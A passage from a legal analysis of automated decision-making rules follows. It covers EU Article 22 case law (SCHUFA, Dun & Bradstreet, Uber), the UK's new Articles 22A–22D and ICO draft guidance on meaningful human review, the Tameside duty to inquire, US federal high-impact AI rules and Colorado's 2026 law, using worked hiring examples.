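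As a result, SCHUFA's scoring was prohibited unless one of the exceptions applied. The only likely basis for an exception was a German law on credit scores. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that law, partly because it regulated how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The judgment contains very little about the bank's employees. A loan officer may have looked at OQ's application and had full authority to approve it. Once the score counts as the decision, the test is how heavily the bank relied on it. This test is close to the "solely or predominantly" wording that the European Parliament unsuccessfully proposed in 2014.

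"Draws strongly" also resembles the critical-input test, but the two can give different answers. The Court relied on a pattern of refusals among applicants with low scores. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 such applicants, but its loan officers would have refused 92 of them without seeing the score because their incomes were too small for the loan. The score changed few outcomes, so it was not a critical input for most of those applicants, yet the bank may still appear to draw strongly on it. A court can get the refusal rate among people with low scores, but it will rarely know how many of them the bank would have refused without the score, because few banks ever hide the scores from their staff.

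A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still turn down many people with high ones. Under the Court's reasoning, the score is then most clearly a decision for people refused because of a low score.

### How far the judgment reaches

OQ's case involved an agency, a bank and a borrower. Organisations that use AI often have a different arrangement, which makes the judgment harder to apply.

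The Court's reading of "decision" arguably also applies when a bank calculates the score itself and a loan officer then decides. The Court derived that reading from the wording of the article before it mentioned any gap in protection, and the wording does not depend on who calculates the score. The judgment could be read more narrowly, because the Court described the gap as a danger "in circumstances such as those at issue", which involved three parties. There is no such gap when the bank produces both the score and the refusal and can explain both. On the narrower reading, the only question would be whether the loan officer's involvement was meaningful. But a bank could then avoid the rule by bringing the same model in-house, which would be a strange result.

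WP251 and SCHUFA often lead to the same result. If the loan officers approve whatever the score suggests without reading the file, the decision is solely automated under both. The results may differ when officers read every file, have real authority and still follow the score almost every time. The bank then has a good argument under WP251 that people make the decision, but under SCHUFA calculating the score may already count as the decision.

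An AI vendor that ranks job applicants looks more like SCHUFA, especially if it sells rankings based on data it has collected for itself. If the employer rarely looks beyond the top 20 when choosing whom to interview, it draws strongly on the ranking, and its decision concerns a possible contract. Many vendors, however, handle applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, which makes them processors under the GDPR. The employer then remains responsible for both the ranking and the choice, as it would be with an in-house model. In practice, though, it may know as little about how the vendor's model ranked the applicants as the bank knew about SCHUFA's score. Before signing the contract, the employer can demand a term that requires the vendor to explain the ranking.

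A case in which a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot and asks what to do is further from the facts of SCHUFA. A recommendation in words can affect a claimant as much as a number can, and the Court's concept of a decision is broad enough to include it. The difficulty is showing that the benefits office draws "strongly" on the recommendation. The Wiesbaden court could point to how banks treat low scores in general. A single chatbot conversation doesn't establish a pattern, and the company behind the chatbot may not know that anyone used the answer to refuse a benefit. A court seems unlikely to treat that company as the decision-maker. A challenge would more naturally be directed at the benefits office, and would depend on what the caseworker did with the answer. If the caseworker copied it into the decision without opening the file, the decision would be solely automated on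 any reading.

Benefit claims raise a smaller doubt, because the holding refers to contracts and a benefit isn't a contract. The referring court asked about contracts because its case concerned a loan. Article 22 itself covers public authorities, and the reasoning probably applies to benefit claims too.

### Objections to the judgment

The most practical objection is that a credit agency cannot tell from its own work whether it is breaking the law. The same score may be a decision when one bank uses it and only background when another does, so an agency that supplies thousands of businesses would have to find out how each of them uses it. The reply is that the agency is in a good position to ask, because it sells scores that customers rely on and can limit that reliance in its contracts. But a contract term against relying "strongly" on the score proves little if the bank still refuses nearly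 everyone with a low one.

A second group of objections is that the legislators considered "predominantly" and left it out, and the Court arguably restored it. Strictly speaking, the Court kept the meaning of "solely" and widened "decision", since no person took part in calculating the score. The Court also interprets EU law by its purpose as well as its wording, and the right would achieve little if two companies could defeat it by dividing the work between them. This argument from purpose is fairly convincing for SCHUFA, but less so for a single bank whose staff examine every application, where nobody has divided the work to avoid the rule.

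Two years earlier, Binns and Veale had also asked where in a chain of steps the decision is. If a score can be a decision, then perhaps so can the search that selected the data for it, or the rule that sent one application to a junior employee and another to a senior one. The requirement of a significant effect limits which steps count, because most early steps do not settle a person's case. It is hard to see why those that do should fall outside the article just because they come early.

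### What the organisation must explain

If the article applies, the person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Researchers argued for years about how much information this requires. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concluded that people could learn how a system works in general but had no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 mentions such an explanation, but recitals do not create rights by themselves. *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) argued in reply that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

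The Court of Justice took a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness insufficient in an automated assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result.

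The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A useful answer might be that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment or two more years at the same address. It would not be enough to send her a detailed description of every step, or the algorithm itself, since a complex formula explains nothing to most people.

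An agency can still invoke trade secrets, but it cannot simply refuse disclosure on that ground, the way SCHUFA did with OQ. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. National law may not decide the outcome in advance by excluding trade secrets from access altogether.

The explanation the Court suggested is easy to produce for a credit score, by changing one figure and calculating again, but harder for a language model. An employer could add the missing qualification to a copy of the application and run the prompt again. But since the same prompt can give different answers, the employer would need to run both versions many times to know whether the qualification made the difference. If the employer instead asked the model why it marked the application red, the model would produce a fluent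 reason that might not match what led to the mark, and the Court asked for the principles *actually* applied.

All of this depends on Article 22 applying. If the phone operator's staff had meaningfully reviewed the application and the agency's assessment had carried little weight, the customer could still have obtained a copy of her data, but she could not have relied on this right to an explanation. An organisation that claims that a person made the decision is therefore also claiming that it owes less of an explanation. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for some systems that only influence a decision.

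### Uber's human reviewers

The best-known dispute about whether human reviewers played any part in a decision concerns Uber, which blocks drivers' accounts when its systems detect signs of fraud. Drivers who had lost their accounts sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber argued that software only flagged suspicious activity and that specialist employees investigated before anyone lost an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

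The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part in the dismissals was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. In related rulings that day concerning Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated several other automated processes as decisions that significantly affected drivers.

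Both Amsterdam courts had the same account of a team that reviewed cases by hand. The district court was satisfied that the team existed, but the appeal court wanted to know what its members could do and what they actually did, and held it against Uber that it had no answer. An organisation in Uber's position therefore needs records of what reviewers looked at and how often they cleared drivers the software had flagged.

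On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, this time for automated deactivations in France. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator passed the complaints to its Dutch counterpart because, under the GDPR, a single authority takes the lead on a company that operates in several EU countries.

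The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer reviews were too low. It also found that the system permanently deactivated drivers whose reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority concluded that these were fully automated decisions in breach of Article 22, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. No court has given a final ruling.

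The Dutch authority's finding about temporary suspensions may matter to more organisations than the size of the fine. It counted a provisional block as a decision in itself, because the driver could not earn through Uber while it lasted. A company may therefore need human involvement in a provisional block, even if a person reviews the case before making it permanent. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that stops payments automatically while it investigates a claimant. If the fine survives the appeal, such an office would need a person to consider the case before the first missed payment, or a law that authorises the automatic stop.

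The Amsterdam appeal court had to decide whether the review that took place was sufficient. The European Data Protection Board describes the French deactivations as automatic and mentions no reviewers. If that description is accurate, the fine shows that regulators will punish full automation severely, but it does little to clarify how much review is enough.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

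In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amended article would have stated when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The three grounds would have stayed the same: contract, law and explicit consent.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The difference is partly presentational, because a decision outside the three grounds would have been unlawful under both versions. But in doubtful cases, courts may read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the text no longer stated the right.

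The change to the contract ground was more substantial. The Commission wanted to allow a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft that marks up the Commission's proposal, includes the accompanying recital. The recital adds that where several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the less intrusive one. The organisation would thus compare automated solutions with each other, while WP251 also requires it to consider whether it needs to automate the decision.

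At present, the recruiter's employer can hardly argue that automated rejection is necessary for 200 applications that one person can read in a week. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that a person could read them would no longer count against the employer, although it would still have to show that the decision was necessary in some other sense. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention after a rejection. EDRi warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

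There is a case for the Commission's change. If a bank can approve a small loan in two seconds, it is not obvious that it should matter legally whether an employee could have approved it the next day. The strict test also gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer for appearance's sake, because a decision with some human involvement does not have to meet the necessity test. An organisation that could automate openly would at least have to tell people about it and give them a way to object.

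The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. The Council moved away from the rewrite early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the February compromise appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later revision went further, with the recital now stating that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions. That the recital survived suggests that the Council had not dropped the subject entirely, and it may have kept some clarification about contracts.

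On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White highlights changes on pseudonymised data, biometric checks, AI training and cookies, but does not mention a rewrite of Article 22. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German objections he describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

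Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's provisions on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to the privacy group noyb in *Ranking*. Any of the Commission's ideas could return in the negotiations. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions can start only after that. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

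## What counts as meaningful human involvement in UK law?

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22, and by more than the European Commission proposed. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. For most solely automated decisions, a UK organisation no longer needs any of the three grounds that the Commission would have kept (contract, law or explicit consent), but it must tell people about the decision and let them challenge it. The change is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so the old article still governs an automated rejection made in January 2026.

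Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as calling this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A token review could make a decision unlawful under the old article, but now it mainly brings the decision under the safeguards.

The organisation still needs a lawful basis for using the data, as for any processing. An employer might rely on its legitimate interests, after weighing them against the applicants' interests. It cannot automate significant decisions on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest", one of the pre-approved public-interest purposes that require no such weighing.

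### The statutory test

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The old article used only the word "solely", which the regulator, the ICO, did not always explain in the same way. Its *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* took the word literally, telling organisations that for a decision to be solely automated "there must be no human involvement". But the ICO had also advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The new wording puts this second, stricter reading into the legislation.

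The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision "is reached by means of profiling". The ICO explains that profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result. A recruiter can easily check the file to see whether an applicant has a licence. Checking a prediction that the applicant will leave within a year is much harder, so a quick look at that prediction should count for less as meaningful involvement.

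This factor is the closest the new articles come to the critical-input test, but it concerns how much of the decision rests on profiling, not whether a different output would have changed the outcome. It is also only one consideration "among other things". It may miss some generated text, such as a plain summary of an asylum interview, which might not be profiling even if the claim fails because of what the summary leaves out.

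Parliament chose a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to approve, refuse or affect them. An analyst who clicks through 500 recommendations without reading them has had that opportunity each time, so none of the 500 decisions counts as entirely automated. The contrast supports a demanding reading of the ordinary test, since Parliament evidently knew how to write a weaker one.

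The same test applies to police forces as to other organisations, but they must provide safeguards only for decisions with adverse effects. A force can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, stating whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. For example, they could use this power to decide whether a five-second review is sufficient.

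### The safeguards and the rule for sensitive data

When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), a general privacy notice is not enough because the explanation must be about the person's own case. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation must respond to a challenge within a month, or three months if the request is complex.

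The person who reviews a challenged decision should see the original facts as well as the data the system used, and consider any new evidence. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor these reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system. Rare reversals are weaker evidence that the system works, since many people with good grounds for a challenge may never make one.

Much of the old prohibition still applies to sensitive data. Article 22B forbids a solely automated significant decision based even partly on special category data, such as data about health or religion, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use. The second is that the use of the data is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and the decision is either necessary for a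 contract or required or authorised by law.

If an applicant's cover letter mentions chemotherapy, the lawfulness of a rejection can therefore depend on how well the recruiter reviews the application. If the model flags the gap in employment as a concern and the recruiter only glances at the file, the employer may have made a prohibited decision. Offering the applicant a review afterwards would not make that decision lawful. If the recruiter reads the letter and decides independently, Article 22B does not apply, but the rules on health data and disability discrimination still do.

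### What the draft guidance expects of a reviewer

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026. It uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). An organisation *must* ensure that human involvement is active and comes before the decision takes effect, while the reviewer can still change the result. Most of the detail about reviewers is a "should". An employer could depart from this detail, but would then need another way to show that its reviewers' involvement was real.

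The reviewer should have enough training to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". "Logic" is difficult to apply to a language model, because nobody can fully trace why it marked one application amber and another red. No review of the model's output could qualify as meaningful if the word required a complete account of its workings, so a more workable reading is that the recruiter should know what instructions the model received, which documents it processed and what it tends to miss. For example, a recruiter who knows that the model often misses the last pages of long applications has a reason to check those pages.

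The reviewer should also have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. Formal authority may not be enough if using it is harder than accepting the model's rating. For example, the employer might let the recruiter interview an applicant rated green immediately but require a manager's written approval to interview one rated red.

Finally, the reviewer should assess the decision and consider the relevant data and factors behind it. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, and wants a record of how the reviewer was involved. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on its work with 30 employers, it says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies. The draft guidance goes a little further by including the assessment itself, since a reviewer who can influence a decision may still not examine the case.

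The draft covers several common arrangements:

| What the person does | Is it meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| An HR manager reviews clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness | Yes |
| A manager spot-checks some of the decisions | Not for the decisions that nobody checks |
| A developer designs or builds the system | No |
| A clerk enters the data and the system decides | No |
| A reviewer looks at the case after the decision, at the person's request | No, this is human intervention |

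The HR manager's case is easy because the system counts late arrivals, and the manager can check the flag against the clocking-in times within a minute or two. The ICO does not say whether the manager asks why the employee was late, or has ever declined to issue a warning. If the system labelled the employee "unreliable", the same brief review would be much less convincing, because the manager would have to work out what the label was based on.

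The position on spot checks will probably affect more organisations. Checking a sample of automated decisions is a sensible way to test a system for errors, but it doesn't change the legal status of the decisions left unchecked. If a manager carefully checks 20 of every 200 decisions, the other 180 have still had no human involvement.

Like WP251, the guidance sets no minimum reading time or override rate. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations already implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

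### Still a draft

The ICO closed its consultation on the guidance on 29 May 2026. It had once planned to publish the final version that spring. On 30 September, a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions. *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) said that the regulator's role and powers would stay the same. On 13 November, the Information Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still referred to "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions. The regulator does not appear to have published a final text by early December.

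The ICO also has to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The regulations requiring it came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The regulations set no new duties for businesses, but the finished code should carry more weight than guidance. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. The code was also unfinished in November. Until the 20th, the ICO was still collecting evidence for it on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

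The statutory test already binds organisations, but the ICO's updated guidance is still a draft and may change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the guidance written for the previous law available until the update is final. An employer that follows the draft could still face a different interpretation in court, but it would be in a much better position than one that waited for the final version.

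### What the recruiter's employer owes each applicant

Tom's rejection falls outside Articles 22A to 22D, as it does outside the EU rule, because the recruiter read his application closely. He therefore has no right under those articles to an explanation or a second look. Leila's application got only a glance, which missed her qualification, so the safeguards probably apply to her rejection. An employer that believes a person decides every case will not have put those safeguards in place, so it may be breaking the law without realising it.

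The employer could now also openly let the model reject all 160 amber and red applicants, as long as it had a lawful basis, used no sensitive data and provided the safeguards. In the EU, the necessity test would probably rule this out.

Open automation would also take much less staff time than a real review. If the recruiter used to read 200 applications in a 40-hour week, or one every 12 minutes, reading the 160 would take 32 hours. If one in ten of those applicants asked for human intervention, reading their 16 applications would take just over three hours. The employer would also have to produce 160 explanations, though software could do much of that work if the employer could establish the real reasons for each mark.

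Leila might be better off with an openly automated decision than with a glance that the employer calls a review. An explanation that the system found no relevant qualification would tell her what to correct, whereas a standard rejection letter would not. But she would have to challenge the decision, and the employer could take up to a month to answer. If interviews are next week, other people might have all 20 places by then, and a review would be of little use. The ICO says that how organisations let people respond should depend partly on how far a decision's effects can still be reversed in time.

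The threshold gives employers a reason to review applications properly, since the safeguards then don't apply. It also means that an applicant whose reviewer reads the file but trusts the model too much has fewer rights under these articles than one rejected without human review.

### The duty to inquire

Administrative law also applies to public authorities, whether or not a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Officials must act fairly, and in some contexts must give reasons. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* points out that both are difficult for an authority that does not understand how AI contributed to its decision. Officials must also take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they decide. Lawyers associate this duty with *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords case.

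Tameside council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year started. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted there was enough time, considered the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

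Lord Diplock, one of the judges, identified two questions: whether the minister had asked himself the right question, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister, who lost the case, knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that the same duty applies when an official acts on AI advice. If the AI materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority needs to find out depends on the statute it is applying and on how heavily it relies on the system.

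Suppose a benefits official refuses a claim largely because a model rated it as a high fraud risk. Lord Diplock's first question would be whether the official considered the legal conditions for the benefit, or only whether the rating was high. On Huq's argument, his second question would cover the rating as well as the claimant's documents, so the official would need to know whether anyone had tested the model on similar claims and how often it was wrong. An official who uses AI only to find the right page in a file would need to know much less about the AI.

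The duty has limits, which Huq acknowledges. In Plantagenet Alliance, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what inquiries to make. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. Lawyers call this test the *Wednesbury* standard.

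Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the information a rational decision requires depends on the circumstances. The reliability of a recommendation matters more when an authority relies on it more heavily.

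Two decisions unrelated to AI give Huq some support. In Balajigari, a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal said that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. AH and IS, a 2025 judgment on immigration detention, goes further. According to *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026), it suggests a more demanding duty of inquiry in some cases where there is initial evidence that the person has severe mental health problems.

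Craig's concern is still serious. A council could read the supplier's test results, find them satisfactory and say that it had made inquiries. Even if a closer look would have shown that the supplier had tested the model on a different kind of claim, a court applying the *Wednesbury* standard might accept that the council had done enough. A stricter standard would let the court examine whether the results justified relying on the model, but it would also draw judges into technical disputes that they may be badly placed to settle.

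A caseworker with a full queue also cannot investigate a language model, but the authority can do most of that work once, before staff start using the tool, and tell them where it tends to fail. Law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the main inputs. Equality law already requires something similar. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

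The duty to inquire does not help Leila if her prospective employer is a private company. Even a benefits claimant may find the duty hard to use, because they have to learn that an official used a model before they can argue that the official relied on an unreliable one. Article 22C does not require the authority to tell the claimant that a model was used if the official's review was meaningful.

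## Which rules cover AI that only influences a decision?

The EU and UK articles on automated decisions usually stop applying once a person has properly reviewed the case. But a recruiter can read two equally good applications in full, have full authority to choose between them, and still prefer one because an AI tool marked it green. The SCHUFA ruling covers some decisions like this, where an organisation draws strongly on a score, but how far it extends is uncertain.

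Other rules depend on what the AI contributed, and can apply even when a person carefully considered the case. US federal agencies have extra duties when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. A new Colorado law will apply when an output "materially influences" one, and a Canadian directive applies when technology merely assists the person who decides.

### The principal-basis test

The US government set out its test in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the management of federal agencies. The memorandum classes AI as *high-impact* if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include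 a person's civil rights, privacy and safety, and their access to jobs, housing, credit, insurance and government services. An output can be *a* principal basis without being the only one, so an agency cannot avoid the definition just by pointing to a second source of evidence.

OMB adds that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". This is the main difference from Article 22.

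Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers and other foreign nationals, and hiring, promoting or dismissing federal employees. Machine translation is also presumed to be high-impact if the translated conversation directly informs an agency's decision. An official who thinks a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

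The presumption is oddly drafted. It covers listed uses in which the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this means an agency has to decide whether the AI output is a principal basis before it knows whether the presumption applies. The sensible reading is that every use in a listed category is presumed high-impact unless the agency shows that the output is not a principal basis.

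A high-impact use brings seven minimum practices. The agency must:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
- monitor the AI's performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal
- let users and the public give feedback

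Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt, and the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

The high-impact label also affects what the public can find out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial products collectively but requires them to report every high-impact use individually. An agency that decides its résumé summariser is not high-impact may therefore have much less to disclose.

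### How the test applies to federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal government, applied the test to recruitment in a memorandum of 27 August 2026. OPM wants agencies to use more AI, partly to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, and it considers most common uses "generally not high-impact". But it attaches stricter conditions than that conclusion suggests.

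OPM describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal". An agency has to identify what in fact justifies a decision. If an official examines the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, the official's own review justifies it. If the official signs the form without examining the evidence, the AI output is the only justification. Human oversight therefore cannot exempt a use by itself, because the existence of a reviewer shows only that somebody had the opportunity to justify the decision independently.

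Drafting job notices is the least worrying use. An AI draft is typically not a principal basis if the responsible official reviews, revises and adopts it, but an official who adopts it without substantive, documented review should treat the use as high-impact. OPM is more careful about qualification requirements and interview questions because they later determine how the agency assesses applicants. The agency must validate them against the job's actual duties before using them. This seems right, since a model that adds an unnecessary degree requirement could exclude more people than any error in a single résumé summary.

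Screening résumés is presumed to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption if the AI finds and summarises the relevant evidence, and an authorised official then reviews the whole package and justifies the decision from the underlying documents. The AI must identify the documents it relied on, and the agency should check its accuracy on a sample of cases, especially decisions that would remove an applicant.

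The official should also be someone who "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves". This condition is close to the critical-input test.

When AI recommends rejecting an applicant, the official may simply copy its reasons. OPM treats this use of AI as high-impact if the official's recorded rationale "merely restates" the AI's and the official hasn't checked it against the application. The rationale has to cite specific material in the application and specific requirements of the job, and the file must contain the official's independent conclusion. "Insufficient relevant experience" would not be enough, but "The post requires two years of supervising staff, and the employment history shows none" might be, if the official had read the employment history.

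Scoring has the strictest conditions. Federal agencies score applicants against a *crediting plan*, which sets out how many points different kinds of experience are worth. Each AI score must be traceable to the plan and to the applicant's answers, so an official can confirm that the plan yields that score. Otherwise the score is probably a principal basis, even if an official certifies it.

A plan that awards two points for each year of supervisory experience is easy to check, but a language model's score of seven out of ten for an essay is much harder, because the model's explanation of the score may be unreliable. OPM weakens the condition somewhat by letting the official review the derivation "in summary form", so an agency might accept the model's explanation as evidence that the score is right.

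An agency that wants to rebut the presumption needs a general determination and a file on each applicant. The determination describes the workflow and explains why the output is not a principal basis for the decision. The agency must reconsider it if the tool or workflow changes, or if an audit shows that the reviews are not working as documented. Each applicant's file must show the official's own reasoning. Comparing the two records should expose an agency whose written procedure requires careful review but whose files contain 160 nearly identical rationales.

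The test is weak because officials can find a justification after the AI has influenced them. Suppose an official sees a recommendation to reject, opens the application to check it and finds a real gap in the applicant's experience. The file will contain an independent, well-sourced reason, but without the recommendation the official might have read the application more generously and put the applicant through. The "same result" condition addresses this problem in principle, but no one can prove from the file what the official would have done without the recommendation. The memorandum does not require agencies to test this by hiding outputs from some reviewers.

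Applicants also cannot enforce the memorandum in court. If an agency wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may have other remedies, but cannot sue the agency for putting its software in the wrong category.

### Colorado's "materially influence"

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that start date on 20 November.

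Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences a decision about employment, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care or essential public services. An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Unlike many privacy laws, the act does not exempt small businesses.

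An organisation must tell people that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the technology played. The person can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Under the UK articles, an applicant has no right to a second review if the first was careful, whereas in Colorado the applicant may have a right to human review even if a person made the original decision.

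Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and must normally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

The attorney general's office also has to write detailed rules, and the hardest question is how small an influence must be to fall outside the law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two options in August. The first would exclude only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. The second would exclude any factor that is not "substantial", which might exclude an AI output if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* predicted that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

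The department chose the second answer in a revised draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw wrote the comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the choice.

The second answer may exclude a small factor even when it settles a close case. Priya's green mark probably got her the interview ahead of similar applicants marked amber, but her experience counted for far more, so an employer could argue that the mark was not a substantial factor. That argument would be much harder to make under the first answer.

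Both August versions also presumed that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker saw it (or it determined what they saw), and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation could rebut the presumption by showing otherwise. Crenshaw objects that this "conflates correlation with causation", because the presumption covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool. Employers would then have less reason to pay for proper review.

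Agreement does not prove influence, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the records. Crenshaw acknowledges that under the October draft, an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, or that the outcome resulted from a consistently applied cut-off.

This works reasonably well for the four applicants. Tom's rejection contradicts his green mark, so there is no presumption. The employer can point to Marek's missing licence and to the recruiter's full reading of Priya's application, but it has no such answer for Leila, whose file the recruiter only glanced at.

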